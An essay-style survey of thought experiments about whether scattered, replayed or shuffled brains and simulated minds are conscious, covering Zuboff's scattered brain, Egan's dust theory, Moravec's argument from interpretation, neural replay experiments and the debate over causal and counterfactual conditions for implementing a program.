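# Greg Egan's dust theory, Zuboff's "The Story of a Brain" and the consciousness of scattered and replayed minds

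## Zuboff's scattered brain and the assumption behind it

The scattered brain, the replayed brain and the dust theory are thought experiments in the philosophy of mind about what has to happen for a conscious experience to occur. While a person looks at a green light, every neuron in their brain goes through a series of states. Suppose that each neuron later goes through the same series again, but this time a machine drives it, its neighbours are gone, or it runs on a different day from the rest. Each part of the brain then does exactly what it did during the experience, and the question is whether the experience recurs.

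Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* appeared in 1981 in Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett's anthology *The Mind's I*. In the story, scientists take a brain apart while trying to keep its owner's experiences going. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) features a Copy, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain and body, whose states an experimenter computes out of order. The novel's dust theory is the hypothesis that a mind exists wherever its states occur among events, however widely those events are scattered across space and time. The roboticist Hans Moravec defended a similar view in his essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, which first appeared in the online magazine Telepolis in June 1996 and has a revised version dated 1998. In the Telepolis text, Moravec holds that only observers outside a simulation would notice if the computer did its steps in a scrambled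 order.

Much of the later dispute depends on functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its role among inputs, outputs and other states, whatever material plays that role. A functionalist might say that pain is the state that injury typically causes and that in turn causes wincing and a wish for the pain to stop. Such a role includes both what happens on one occasion and counterfactuals, which are facts about what the system would have done had its input or its state been different. A replay removes these counterfactuals, because an experimenter forces the system through a recorded sequence of its own states. The system's parts no longer determine one another, and the sequence unfolds in the same way whatever the input.

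### The story, one condition at a time

In Zuboff's story, a wealthy young man has a disease that is destroying all of his body except the nervous system. His scientist friends remove his brain, keep it alive in a bath of nutrients and attach a machine that can induce any pattern of neural firing. They study paid subjects to learn which patterns go with pleasant situations, then induce those patterns in the brain. For example, the machine induces the pattern that would have occurred if he had looked through a hole in a frozen pond. There is no pond and he has no eyes, but the friends assume he experiences seeing it.

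The scientists are confident because they assume what Zuboff calls the neural theory of experience, which holds that the pattern of neural activity alone determines whether an experience occurs and what it is like. Some of them think the activity causes the experience, while others think it is the experience. Both groups reason that the body and the pond matter only because they normally produce the activity.

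Then a drunken watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. One of the scientists, Bert, suggests running a tiny wire between each pair of neurons that the split has disconnected, so that impulses can cross as before. His colleague Cassander objects that the group has already set aside the body and its surroundings because it could produce the activity without them, and now proposes to set aside *proximity*, the closeness of the two halves, for the same reason. But proximity might be part of what it takes for a whole brain to have an experience, in which case the wires would preserve the firing without the experience. The others are not persuaded, and ask how the hemispheres would know that wires had replaced the usual attachment. They argue that no structure responsible for speech or thought would encode the fact, and that if they connected a mouth to the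 brain, the young man would tell them how much he was enjoying himself.

In the story, the wires fail because an impulse takes longer to travel along them than to cross an intact brain, which would garble the pattern. Radio links also cause a delay. Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, points out that engineers could avoid this problem, because signals travel much faster through fibre-optic cable than through neurons. A long cable could therefore carry a signal as quickly as a short stretch of nerve. So a brain spread over miles, whose parts still trigger one another's activity, is physically possible, and a reader can accept that such a brain is conscious without accepting anything that comes later in the story.

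Bert proposes doing without transmission. The group fits each hemisphere with an "impulse cartridge", a device that feeds impulses into the severed neurons, preloaded with the impulses the other hemisphere would have sent. The halves fire as they would have fired together, but neither affects the other, so this time the group has dropped *causal connection*. Cassander is more worried than before and gets the same reply, that nothing in the neural activity could register whether an impulse came from a radio or a recording.

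Once the impulses come from storage, one laboratory can run its half of the pattern today and the other can run the rest tomorrow. Each hemisphere still receives its impulses at the right moments relative to its own firing, so the gap doesn't affect either one, and the group gives up *synchronization*. It also gives up *topology*, the arrangement in which the hemispheres face each other.

Ten centuries later humanity fills the galaxy, and billions of people want a share in the project. The scientists' successors have met the demand by dividing the brain further. If two halves with cartridges can sustain an experience, so can four quarters, and so on down to one neuron in each bath, with its own cartridge and attendant. The result is a scattered brain, in which the neurons lie apart but each fires as it would have in the whole brain. The attendants again make sure that the neurons fire in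 the right order, although their predecessors had let the two hemispheres run on different days. Zuboff's narrator suggests that programming would have become absurd without the order, and adds that nobody reflected on the change.

When his neuron wears out, an attendant named Spoilar replaces it with a fresh one of the same type, as everyone does. This violates the condition of *neural identity*, but even the doubters hardly defend that condition, since metabolism constantly replaces the matter in a living neuron. Then another man's bath breaks minutes before his neuron is due to fire, and Spoilar's neuron, which is of the same type, could stand in for it. He first thinks of carrying his bath to the other man's place, but since position doesn't matter, the neuron can stay where it is and fire twice, once for each experience. By the same logic, a single neuron of each type could replace all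 the others of that type by firing repeatedly. And since no neuron could register that it was repeating itself, or where its firing came in the order, one firing of each type would do for every possible experience. Ordinary heads already supply those firings, so Spoilar asks what all the attendants are doing there.

A second attendant, also called Spoilar, reaches the same conclusion through a different accident. He has linked his neuron into a long chain of others and finds that one firing can belong to two patterns at once, the chain's and the programmed experience's. Later, when intruders have killed many of the neurons, he notices the heads of the attendants bending over the baths. Neurons of every type are always firing in each head, so if neither position nor causal connection matters, the pattern he was waiting to complete already exists there. Both men conclude that physiology, understood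 this way, undermines itself.

### "How would the neuron know?"

The scientists give one strong answer to nearly every protest. A neuron responds to the impulse that reaches it, regardless of that impulse's history. If a cartridge delivers the same impulse at the same moment as a neighbouring neuron would have, the receiving neuron behaves identically. Blackmon makes the point with his own version, in which a master computer drives every neuron in a brain on a preset schedule. The neurons show the same pattern of activation as before. Activation no longer spreads from one neuron to the next, but this makes no difference to any individual neuron.

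It follows that no part of the brain can register the change, so the young man could neither mention it nor think about it. But the whole may still be affected, because it can have properties that depend on how its parts are related, and those properties need not leave any trace in the parts. In their reflections on *The Story of a Brain*, Dennett and Hofstadter (1981) ask whether a similar argument would prove that books are unnecessary, since a publisher could print the alphabet once. A printed letter has the same shape whatever letters are beside it, but a page of a novel still differs from a page of the alphabet.

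To get from "no part registers it" to "the experience survives", the scientists must also assume that experience depends only on the states of the parts, taken one at a time. They never argue for this assumption, and rely instead on the word "pattern" without settling what a pattern includes. Spoilar's last step fails if a pattern includes the order of the firings, and the cartridges have already destroyed the pattern if it includes which firing caused which.

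The mouth would provide less evidence of experience than the scientists suppose. The brain's signals would drive it, so once cartridges dictate all the firing, the mouth would report pleasure whenever the programmed pattern contained such a report, whether or not anyone felt anything. One attendant imagines bringing the single neurons together from their separate baths before attaching the mouth, but that would restore some of the lost conditions whose importance is in dispute.

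Rejecting the scientists' reply also raises a problem. Suppose that consciousness requires the spread of activation. Blackmon imagines a brain with all its neurons in their normal places but with barriers between them, while the master computer fires each one. On this view nobody is conscious. Then the computer removes the barriers and in the same instant stops sending its signals. A person wakes up, although no neuron has changed its state or its behaviour. Blackmon thinks this looks like magic, and compares it to the way a woman in San Francisco becomes a widow when her husband dies in New York, though nothing in her body shows it. The comparison seems a little unfair, because removing the barriers does change something physical. The neurons now act on one another, and a defender of the view can say that this is the difference that matters. The defender still has to explain why it matters,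 which is Blackmon's better point.

Accepting the reply implies that there are a great many minds. If the pattern is enough, and a spare neuron fires in step with a neuron in someone's brain, then the spare neuron and the rest of that brain form a second collection with the same pattern and so the same experience. Other people's heads contain plenty of neurons that happen to fire in step with one in that brain, so such collections would exist even without a computer to produce them. Blackmon does not count this as a refutation, because no contradiction follows and the alternatives may be just as strange.

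Dennett and Hofstadter raise a separate problem with the cartridges, which Zuboff presents as simple gadgets. Each must contain a lifetime of impulses in the right order and with the right timing. Dennett and Hofstadter compare this to building a device that supplies a television with ten channels of invented but realistic programmes, which they consider perhaps possible in principle but impossible in fact, because only the real world holds enough information. The problem is serious for anyone who wants to give the young man endless new experiences. It is much less serious for a replay, because the brain has already produced the signals and the experimenter only has to store them.

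### Where functionalism parts company with the story

The story is a direct objection to the neural theory of experience. Functionalism is a different theory, and only some of Zuboff's steps are a problem for it. A functionalist can accept the wires and the radio if their timing is good enough, because impulses still cross between the halves and each neuron keeps its role. Spoilar's replacement neuron is acceptable too. The cartridges are a problem because they would deliver the same stored impulses to one hemisphere even if the other had fired differently. The neurons still go through the same sequence of states, but they no longer have the same role.

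So the argument applies to functionalism only if a function is just a sequence of states. A functionalist who counts the unused alternatives as part of the function can agree with Cassander when the cartridges are introduced and follow the argument no further, without addressing distance, topology or the identity of neurons.

### A laboratory version

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, rebuilt Zuboff's story from techniques that neuroscientists already use on single cells and small networks. They start from the working hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes consciousness, and after each step they ask the reader whether to keep it. In their thought experiment, a participant sees a green light on a screen and presses a button to report it. Meanwhile, a device records every action potential, the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals,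 from every neuron in her brain. No such device exists. The largest electrode array they cite had 65,536 channels, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

In the first step, the experimenters play the recording back through a voltage clamp on each neuron. A voltage clamp is an amplifier that compares a cell's voltage with a target value and injects the current needed to remove the difference. Here the target is the recorded voltage, so the clamp overrides every other influence on the cell. During the recording, a pulse in one neuron made a second neuron fire a moment later. During the replay, both neurons fire with the same timing, but the clamps cause both pulses. The synapses, the junctions through which neurons normally affect one another, still work but no longer affect the firing. A reader who thinks the participant now sees nothing must explain why the same firing was accompanied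 by an experience during the recording but not during the replay.

In the second step, the experimenters shine light on the brain, which closes genetically modified receptors on the participant's neurons and blocks transmission at every synapse. The neurons fire exactly as before, because the clamps already controlled their firing. Anyone who holds that consciousness survives the first step but ends at the second has to locate consciousness in the biochemistry of the synapse.

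In the third step, a surgeon cuts out the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, and keeps the tissue alive. The experimenters play the recording into this tissue and the rest of the brain, first with the severed tissue in place and then with it moved elsewhere. If the experience survives the cut but not the move, consciousness depends on distance, and Gidon and colleagues ask whether the size of a brain would then matter too. If it survives both, there is no reason to think a second cut or a thousandth would end it, and single neurons scattered over a wide area would still form a conscious brain. Theories of consciousness disagree about which step, if any, ends the experience.

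Gidon and colleagues reverse the order of Zuboff's story. Zuboff separates the parts of the brain before they stop affecting one another, so doubts about the cartridges mix with doubts about half a brain in a laboratory across town. Gidon and colleagues remove the influence first, while the brain is still intact in the head, so their argument depends mostly on the first replay. They also contrast their procedure with an older proposal by Zenon Pylyshyn, who imagined microchips gradually replacing neurons and doing the same job. The chips would preserve the causal relations between neurons in a different material. Because a replay removes those relations, functionalists can accept that the chips would preserve experience but deny that a replay would. In a sequel, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), the same researchers simulated a network of five neurons and replayed its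 response to green light. During the replay, the network ran through one fixed sequence whatever the colour of the light. They concluded that a functionalist should expect the replay to change the experience.

The button press cannot show whether the participant saw green. In the first two steps, the recording drives the motor neurons that move her hand, so she would press the button even if she saw nothing or her visual cortex had been removed. SelfAwarePatterns (2022), in *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?*, extends the point to all other behaviour and to brain scans, which would only pick up the recording. Asking her afterwards would not help either. After the first step she might remember the episode, but the forced firing could presumably create that memory by itself. If memories are stored in the strength of synaptic connections, a brain with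 blocked synapses cannot form any, so she would recall nothing whether or not she had experienced something.

Gidon and colleagues nevertheless call their experiment a "decisive strategy" for telling whether consciousness is based on neural activity or on cause and effect. That is hard to accept for a replay of the whole brain. A partial replay is more promising, and they mention something close to one. Implants in the visual cortex let blind patients see, sometimes in colour. Most of such a patient's brain runs freely, so her report is her own. On theories that say consciousness requires neurons to affect one another, adding more electrodes could eventually weaken her vision, when one would expect it to improve.

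### Schapiro's poll

In April 2022 the neuroscientist Anna Schapiro ran an informal Twitter poll on a similar sequence of cases. She asked respondents to imagine that a device records every voltage spike in their brains for thirty seconds while they wave to themselves in a mirror, and that clamps then induce the same spikes in the same order. According to SelfAwarePatterns, 70% thought they would see themselves waving again. The figure fell to 28% when the synapses were blocked, 24% when laboratories around the world each received some of the neurons and fired them on schedule, and 11% when a mix-up over time zones put the firings in the wrong order.

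By far the largest drop comes at a point where the firing does not change. Some respondents may believe that the chemistry of the synapse itself matters. Others may have pictured the first replay as a nudge to a working brain, and noticed the missing causes only when the next question mentioned blocked synapses. The blogger behind SelfAwarePatterns reasoned somewhat in this second way, allowing that the first replay might involve consciousness and placing the clear break in causation at the blocked synapses, although the clamps already controlled the firing. Scattering the neurons, the strangest feature of Zuboff's story, lowered the figure by only four more points.

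These figures are weak evidence. People who answer a poll on one researcher's Twitter account are not a representative sample of any wider population, and SelfAwarePatterns reports percentages without the number of respondents, so the gap between 28% and 24% may be chance. Schapiro also asked only about a similar experience, not an identical one, so the 70% is a weaker endorsement of the neural theory than it looks. Even a larger and better poll would measure only what people believe about replayed brains, and the order and wording of the questions can shift those beliefs without changing anything about the brain.

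## The case that scattered and replayed minds are conscious

Neither behaviour nor testimony can settle whether a replayed brain is conscious, so people who think scattered minds are conscious start with a mind that many readers will accept as conscious, one that runs as a program on an ordinary computer. They then change how the computer works, step by step, until hardly any computer is left. At each step they ask what the mind could have lost.

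### Durham's experiments on his Copy

In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham has his brain and body scanned in Sydney in 2045 and runs the result as a Copy, which thinks seventeen times more slowly than a living person. His four earlier Copies shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of subjective time, so he disables that option before the fifth wakes. This fifth Copy remembers planning the research and agrees to take part.

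In the first experiment the Copy counts to ten at about one number a second. The computer normally produces a complete description of him for every millisecond of his time. Durham lengthens the interval to five milliseconds, then ten, and after several more trials to ten seconds, so that the computer fully describes the Copy only at the start and end of the count. A second Copy with the same sensory input runs at the standard setting as a control, and neither knows which one he is. The Copy waves a hand in front of his face, and the motion looks smooth. During the ten-second trial he presses a cut on his arm, and it hurts. The final description will contain a memory of the pain, but he reasons that remembering pain is different from feeling it. He can only suppose that the experience lies somewhere in the partial results that the computer generates and discards while it solves the equations.

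In the second experiment, the computer again describes every millisecond, but Durham changes the order. It computes the states backwards, then the odd-numbered ones before the even, then every tenth, twentieth and hundredth state, and then all ten thousand in a pseudo-random order. The Copy counts to ten each time and feels no break. Durham cannot talk to him during a shuffled run, because to compute a late state first, the computer must already have everything the Copy will have seen and heard by then. When the Copy asks him to count aloud, Durham has to use a recording. According to SuperSummary's plot outline, the third experiment splits the model among thousands of processor clusters around the world and scatters it through time, with the same result.

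In *The Dust Theory*, a list of questions and answers he posted in 2007 and revised in 2009, Egan says that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's starting state determines his final state however the computer gets from one to the other, so he will always remember and report ten smooth seconds. The Copy raises the same objection in the novel, and Durham concedes it by writing out that (1 + 2) + 3 = 1 + (2 + 3). Egan defends the scenes only as something an obsessed man might try in case something surprising happened.

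Another problem with the backward run is that a computer almost certainly cannot reach the state at ten seconds without working through thousands of states in between. The computer scientist Susan Stepney makes this objection in *Dust*, a web page about the novel, and Egan accepts it. An algorithm called Hashlife can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, but Egan doubts that it would help to simulate a human body. He suggests instead that the computer could first calculate the intermediate states in some obscure encoding, then produce them in the ordinary encoding in any order Durham likes.

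This repair makes the scene possible but weakens it as a thought experiment, because the whole sequence has now run once in the correct order, in encoded form. A sceptic can say that the Copy experienced his ten seconds during that run, and that the shuffled states that followed were only a record of it. Someone who thinks that encodings make no difference to a Copy will find it hard to disagree.

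### From shuffled states to dust

Even so, there is a good argument for the Copy's view that doesn't depend on the trials. Operating systems routinely pause a program, store it and resume it on a different processor, and nobody supposes that a conscious program would notice. Each state of a Copy contains his memories up to that moment but no record of when or where a machine produced it. If a machine in Oslo computes his five-thousandth state on Tuesday and a machine in Lima computes the state before it on Wednesday, both states are the same as if one machine had computed them in order. Someone who denies that the shuffled Copy is conscious therefore has to hold that the date of a calculation can remove an experience without changing any thought in it.

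The scientists in Zuboff's story gave a similar reply about neurons, but it had a gap, because a whole can lose something even if none of its parts changes. The gap is narrower for the Copy. Each of his states describes his entire brain at one moment, so shuffling the states preserves the relations among his neurons at that moment and could disrupt only the relations between moments.

In a passage that Stepney quotes, the Copy reflects that the program computed his life in the order DBCEA, yet it still felt like ABCDE. He concludes that the flow of cause and effect inside the computer had nothing to do with the flow of his experience, and that only the pattern matters. If so, the same states could have arisen by chance, with no program behind them. He has already experienced events thousands of kilometres and hundreds of seconds apart as if they were together. In a passage collected by Goodreads,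 he infers that other creatures could consist of points scattered across the galaxy, made of the same events as we are but in a different arrangement. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000), a critical study of the novel, quotes its description of the underlying dust, which has no space or time and is "just a set of random events".

That inference goes beyond the experiments, in which a program still computed every state from the Copy's starting point and the rules of the model. Durham changed only the timing. Even if states can come in any order, they may still need something to compute them. The Copy partly sees this, and wonders whether he might as well claim that a warehouse full of paint and canvas contains the complete works of Rembrandt. He also sees that his point of view is less secure than an astronaut's. Relativity can stretch time differently for different observers, but it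 never cuts time up and shuffles the pieces. If he insists that his time is the orderly one, then the outside world must be in fragments, including the computer he runs on.

A defender of dust theory can still ask what the missing program would have added, beyond making the states match. Some people require a causal link between the states, and Egan answers them that causality is nothing more than correlation between the states.

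### A world meant to outlast its computer

If the dust theory is true, switching off the computer doesn't end a Copy, because his next state occurs somewhere else. Durham believes this has happened to him repeatedly. He remembers being a Copy, being shut down, and waking to find some other explanation for what he had been through. He therefore decides to start a world on a computer and let it continue without the computer.

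The world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once, each following a fixed rule based on the states of its neighbours. Farnell describes it as a six-dimensional automaton that can build more of itself, named TVC after Turing, von Neumann and Chiang. According to Danny Reviews, Durham plans to run it for only a few minutes, with Copies of himself, the programmer Maria Deluca and sixteen rich clients who want to live forever. The states that would have come after the run stops are supposed to exist in the dust already.

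In the pure form of the theory, this world would exist even if nobody ever computed its opening, so the few minutes of computing seem to add nothing. Egan doesn't dispute that the same events would happen to some version of the characters whatever they did. He replies that some people who believed this would become passive and others would carry on, and that he chose the more interesting story.

Durham also wants to prove that he is sane. He starts the automaton in a Garden-of-Eden configuration, a state that no earlier state could have produced under the automaton's rule. He reasons that if he later finds himself inside the automaton and can trace its history back to that state, the launch is the only past that could explain his experience.

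The mathematician Yair Glasner wrote to Egan to point out a mistake in this plan. By a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill, a cellular automaton has Garden-of-Eden configurations, which are states that no state can lead to, if and only if some of its states have more than one possible past. The reason is easiest to see in a system with only eight possible states, each of which leads to exactly one next state. If one of the eight never comes next, the eight states must lead to seven or fewer, so at least two of them lead to the same one. Moore and Myhill's theorem covers infinite grids, where this counting argument fails.

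So the feature that gives Durham a definite beginning also means that he can't, in general, work backwards to it. He might happen to be in a state with only one possible past, but nothing in his plan guarantees it. Even then, he couldn't work backwards under the pure theory, because it lets states join into a history whether or not they follow the automaton's rule.

Egan says he takes the dust theory "not very seriously", mainly because our world is more orderly than the theory would lead us to expect. But he adds that he hasn't heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds.

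### Moravec's argument from interpretation

Egan recommends Moravec's essay as a discussion of essentially the same idea. Moravec reaches it without any experiment, by asking what makes a physical process count as a simulation at all. Moravec (1999), in *Existence as Ascription*, a short sequel, states the first premise outright and enlarges on the last. Together the two essays give the following argument:

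1. A properly designed mind in a computer can have conscious experiences, just as a mind in a brain can.
2. The encoding has no limits. A computer can store the simulation's numbers in binary or Roman numerals, as charges on chips or marks on tape, and the relation between the machine and the simulated world can be as indirect as one likes.
3. A process encodes a simulation if some mapping takes its states to views of the simulated world, and a huge lookup table, with one view listed for each state, is such a mapping.
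4. For any process and any sequence of views, there is a table that takes one to the other. An interpreter could therefore read any process as any world.
5. A mind inside a simulation interprets its own states as thoughts and perceptions, so it doesn't need anyone outside to hold the table.

Moravec concludes that every possible world is as real to any conscious inhabitants it has as ours is to us. In his view, the jostling of atoms in a rock is the working of a self-aware mind, given the right table for interpreting it.

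Readers who accept the first two premises will probably want to reject the third and allow only reasonably simple mappings. Moravec answers that there is no obvious place to draw the line. A translation that takes too much computation today may be practical in a century, and people have often dismissed foreign speech as gibberish because they didn't know the language. If a simulated person is conscious, it would be odd for that to depend on how good our decoding software is.

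Moravec supports the fifth premise with a story. An experimenter builds a conscious program, which lives in a virtual world inside the same computer, and a translating box that lets him talk to it. On the way home he is killed and the box is destroyed, and nobody else suspects that the computer contains anyone. Later, people find his notes, build a new box and attach it, and the program tells them about its life in the meantime. Moravec thinks the program was its own observer all along.

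The story makes a strong case that an unobserved program can be conscious, but a weaker case that the mind in the rock is. The new box lets people hear things that the dead man's notes didn't contain, because the computer had kept working in the meantime. A box attached to a rock couldn't do the same unless its makers had put the whole life story into the box.

### A four-tick clock

A clock that ticks four times and a counter that can display 0, 1, 2 or 3 illustrate the fourth premise. A table assigns one display to each tick. Each tick has four possible displays, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables. Under one of them the clock counts 0, 1, 2, 3. Under another it counts down, and under a third it shows 2 every time. Every sequence of four displays appears in exactly one table, so in Moravec's sense the clock "runs" all of them.

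The clock needs four distinguishable ticks. A pendulum with only two positions, left and right, gives a table only two entries, so it could only alternate between two displays. Moravec's examples avoid this limit because the atoms in a rock are very unlikely to repeat an arrangement exactly, and the passage of time never repeats.

Choosing one table out of 256 takes eight bits, since 2⁸ = 256. Writing down four displays, at two bits each, also takes eight bits. The table therefore contains the entire sequence, and the clock supplies only a state to match with each entry. Likewise, a table that made a clock run Durham's Copy through one count to ten would have ten thousand entries, each a full description of a brain and body, and someone would have to calculate them all before writing the table.

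Stepney objects to the dust theory that if the right states are scattered through space and time, something has to pick them out and put them in order, and that thing then holds all the information that used to be in the sequence. In the limit, she argues, the theory needs only a single zero and a single one, plus a suitable transformation. Her page reproduces a 1999 newsgroup post in which Joe Slater imagines Egan's last novel as a sheet of white cardboard with one spot of ink, from which readers derive every possible story.

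At a fifth tick, a real counter shows the next number, and people can learn something from it that they hadn't already worked out. The table has only four lines. A fifth could be added in four different ways, and nothing about the clock favors any of them. A disguised simulation differs from an imaginary one in the same way. An encrypted simulation looks like noise to anyone without the key, but a short key will decode as many further states as the computer produces, whereas a table needs a new entry for every state.

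This objection answers part of Moravec's challenge to say where the permissible encodings end, because it gives a reason to treat a short key differently from a complete record. It doesn't supply a sharp boundary, since decoders can be any size between the two, and it is hard to believe that a mind disappears when its decoder grows past a certain number of pages. The objection also concerns what outsiders can learn from a process, and Moravec can reply that whether the process contains a conscious mind is a different question.

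### Moravec's reply

Moravec accepts much of the objection. He says the clock is superfluous, since an observer could read the book of world descriptions without it. He compares the set of all interpretations to a library of every possible book. Finding a particular book there takes as much effort as writing it, because the reader has to choose each letter. The library as a whole contains no information. Yet some of its books have characters who make sense of their own stories, and Moravec thinks these characters can appreciate their own existence even if the library is worthless to people outside it.

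But a character can interpret itself only if it is already a subject of some kind, and the question was whether the clock or the rock contains one. Moravec's own account of human consciousness makes the difficulty worse. He describes consciousness as a story that the brain tells about itself, and says the connections of the neural machinery enforce the relationships that give the story its meaning. A clock has no such connections, and the table lists the results they would have produced.

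Moravec's reply relies on Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anything physical embodies them. On this view, the abstract relationships that make up a mind exist by themselves, and a robot, a brain or a book is only a means of looking at them. The reply is consistent, but it changes the conclusion from the claim that every process implements every mind to the claim that minds don't need to be implemented. If a reader is willing to call a Copy conscious because of what its computer does, the argument gives them little reason to agree that the computer was never necessary.

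Moravec's view of replays also follows from his Platonism. He treats exact simulations, rough ones, films, novels and even random gibberish alike, as images of realities that exist anyway, with the more detailed images merely in sharper focus. He answers the objection that one can intervene in a running simulation but not in a recording by saying that a book can respond too, as old teaching texts did when they sent the reader to different pages for different answers. He says that any interactive mechanism, including a human being, amounts to a compact encoding of a script with responses to every possible history of inputs.

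A script that allowed for only thirty yes-or-no inputs would need 2³⁰ endings, more than a billion, so "compact" is misleading. More importantly, the recording that Gidon and colleagues imagine playing into a brain has only one branch, so Moravec's comparison with branching teaching texts doesn't apply to it. That leaves him only Platonism to support the view that a plain recording is as good as a life.

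### Suffering that nobody causes

In *Permutation City*, the neurosurgeon John Vines is the first person to run a conscious Copy of himself. The Copy says it feels like being buried alive and asks to be let out. Vines shuts it down and repeats the demonstration several times, reasoning that running exactly the same simulation again cannot cause any more distress.

Moravec's view implies that the first run caused no suffering either. If a simulation is a window onto a world that exists regardless, the suffering in that world exists whether or not anyone runs the simulation. He calls the moral implications "scary" and accepts them. The creator of a sealed simulation full of people in agony is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters, because in both cases the "authors merely look on". Running such a simulation matters morally only because of its effects outside it,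 for instance if it warps the people who watch, or if tormented minds escape into data networks. He extends this to "secure physical enclosures", so it applies to human prisoners as well as programs. He says a person in the street is no more real than a character in a book, but mistreating the person is worse because the consequences spread irreversibly into our own future.

This misidentifies what makes cruelty wrong. Most people think that torturing a prisoner in a sealed room is wrong because of what it does to the prisoner, and would think so even if it could never affect anyone outside. Anyone more confident of that than of Moravec's premises has a reason to reject one of the premises, most obviously the Platonism.

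Egan takes the other side. He writes that he most regrets the novel's uncritical treatment of a plan to evolve intelligent creatures inside a simulated universe. He came to think that anyone who carried out such a plan would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient beings would suffer and die in the process. That judgement makes sense only if running the simulation causes suffering that would not otherwise have occurred. Under the pure dust theory, the suffering would occur whether or not anyone ran the simulation.

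## The case that causes and unused alternatives matter

If running a simulation can cause suffering that would not otherwise exist, then a mind needs more than the right states. Some people think each state must cause the next. Others think the system must be one that would have responded differently to different inputs. A working brain meets both conditions and a fully replayed brain meets neither, so we can't tell from Zuboff's cartridges which one matters. Later thought experiments remove only one of the two.

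### What makes a neuron fire

In the replay that Gidon and colleagues describe, a neuron's pulse still travels down its axon, the fibre that leads to other neurons, but the controller that operates the clamps now determines when those neurons fire. Anyone who thinks an experience consists of neurons acting on one another can therefore say that the replay preserves the timing of the firing but not the experience.

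Corbin (2001), in the mailing-list post *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, describes a version that is easier to picture. A huge board of electric lights plays the Game of Life, and a conscious person exists as a pattern on the board. Circuits under the board work out each new arrangement of lights from the last. Then a mechanical arm replaces the circuits and lays painted sheets from a stack on the board, so that the same patterns appear in the same order. Corbin says that the playback is not conscious, and that anyone who disagrees will end up accepting the dust theory. Corbin treats that consequence as a reason to deny that the playback is conscious, though Egan's character Durham would welcome it.

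Gidon and colleagues raise a difficulty for the causal view. If experimenters recorded the activity of a heart's muscle cells and replayed it into them, the heart would still pump blood even though its cells no longer affected one another, so why should consciousness require them to? Part of the answer is that a normal heart also speeds up when its owner runs, while a replayed heart would keep to the recorded rhythm. The comparison doesn't settle the matter until someone says whether consciousness is more like pumping, which a replay preserves, or like responding to exertion, which it loses.

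Even if Egan is right that causality is only correlation between states, a working brain has a correlation that the replay lacks. On his view, it makes no sense to object that the states in the dust match without causing one another. But a correlation holds across many cases, so one matching sequence isn't enough to establish it. Suppose experimenters run the replay a hundred times and silence the first neuron in half of the runs. The second neuron fires in all hundred. In a working brain where the second neuron depends on the first, it would fire in about fifty.

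The dust also lacks causal links between a Copy's states. If someone throws two dice a million times and keeps only the throws in which they match, the dice are perfectly correlated in the throws that remain, but only because of the selection. On the next throw, you still can't predict one die from the other. The dust theory finds a Copy's next state by the same kind of selection. Every state that fits has countless others around it that don't, and nothing about the present state makes the fitting one more likely.

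Durham's shuffled trials are different, because another starting point would have changed the states throughout, whatever order the computer produced them in. A reader can therefore accept that the shuffled Copy is conscious and still reject the dust theory.

### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers had already met this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, because radiation from outside keeps altering it slightly. Call its condition during the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇. Now take a machine that alternates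 between two states, A and B, and define:

- A = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇
- B = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

Under these definitions the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the machine does. Similar definitions would fit the rock to any other sequence. John Searle similarly claimed that under some interpretation his wall runs the word processor WordStar. Moravec used his lookup table to find minds in rocks, whereas Putnam concluded that computation cannot be what makes something a mind.

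Chalmers answers that the rock reproduces only a trace, the series of states from a single run. If a program has a rule that A leads to B, an object that implements it must go to a state corresponding to B whenever it is in a state corresponding to A, however it got there. The rock fails this test, since a slight change in its surroundings could have sent it into a different state. If the program also has a rule that C leads to D, the object must have a state that corresponds to C and would lead to one corresponding to D, even if this run never reached C.

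This requirement is too weak by itself. Chalmers shows that a clock and a dial can implement any program that takes no input, including its unused transitions, because each setting of the dial supplies a new series of clock states to label as program states. Adding inputs helps, but a device that behaves correctly and records everything it receives would still qualify, and so might a giant lookup table. Chalmers therefore requires the program's states to have parts, as brain states do. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must depend on one another in the right way. Fake implementations are still logically possible, but their size grows exponentially. One with three parts would grow by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, in a hundred steps.

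Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, take a similar position. Under their definition, an implementation has to hold across a range of inputs and disturbances, and they expressly exclude a correspondence read off one recorded run. They also want the internal mechanisms to respond correctly when someone interferes with them, because a complete lookup table could produce all the right outward behaviour.

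On any of these definitions, a functionalist can reject the replay argument at its first step, because the clamped brain no longer implements what it implemented during the recording. Maudlin (1989) replies to Zuboff in *Computation and Consciousness* that the brain no longer runs the same program once the cartridges are in place.

The drawback is that the difference between seeing green and seeing nothing now depends partly on events that never happened. The participant saw a green light, and no red light came on. It is hard to see how what her brain would have done with a red light could contribute to what she experienced.

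Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, sharpens the difficulty by removing the alternatives one at a time. A robot with a supposedly conscious program looks at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Bishop deletes a branch the robot never enters while looking at the square, then another, until only a single fixed series of steps is left. If the final robot experiences nothing, at least one deletion must have dimmed or ended the experience, although the deleted code was not running.

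Chalmers objected that the final robot is a clockwork toy, insensitive to its input. Bishop replied that a broken camera can also make a robot insensitive. If an image of a red square gets stuck in the robot's memory, its program receives the same data as before and presumably supports the same experience. This reply is weaker than the original argument, because the program behind the broken camera could still respond to a different image if one reached it, while the deletions destroy that ability. But the functionalist still has to explain how deleting idle code can affect an experience.

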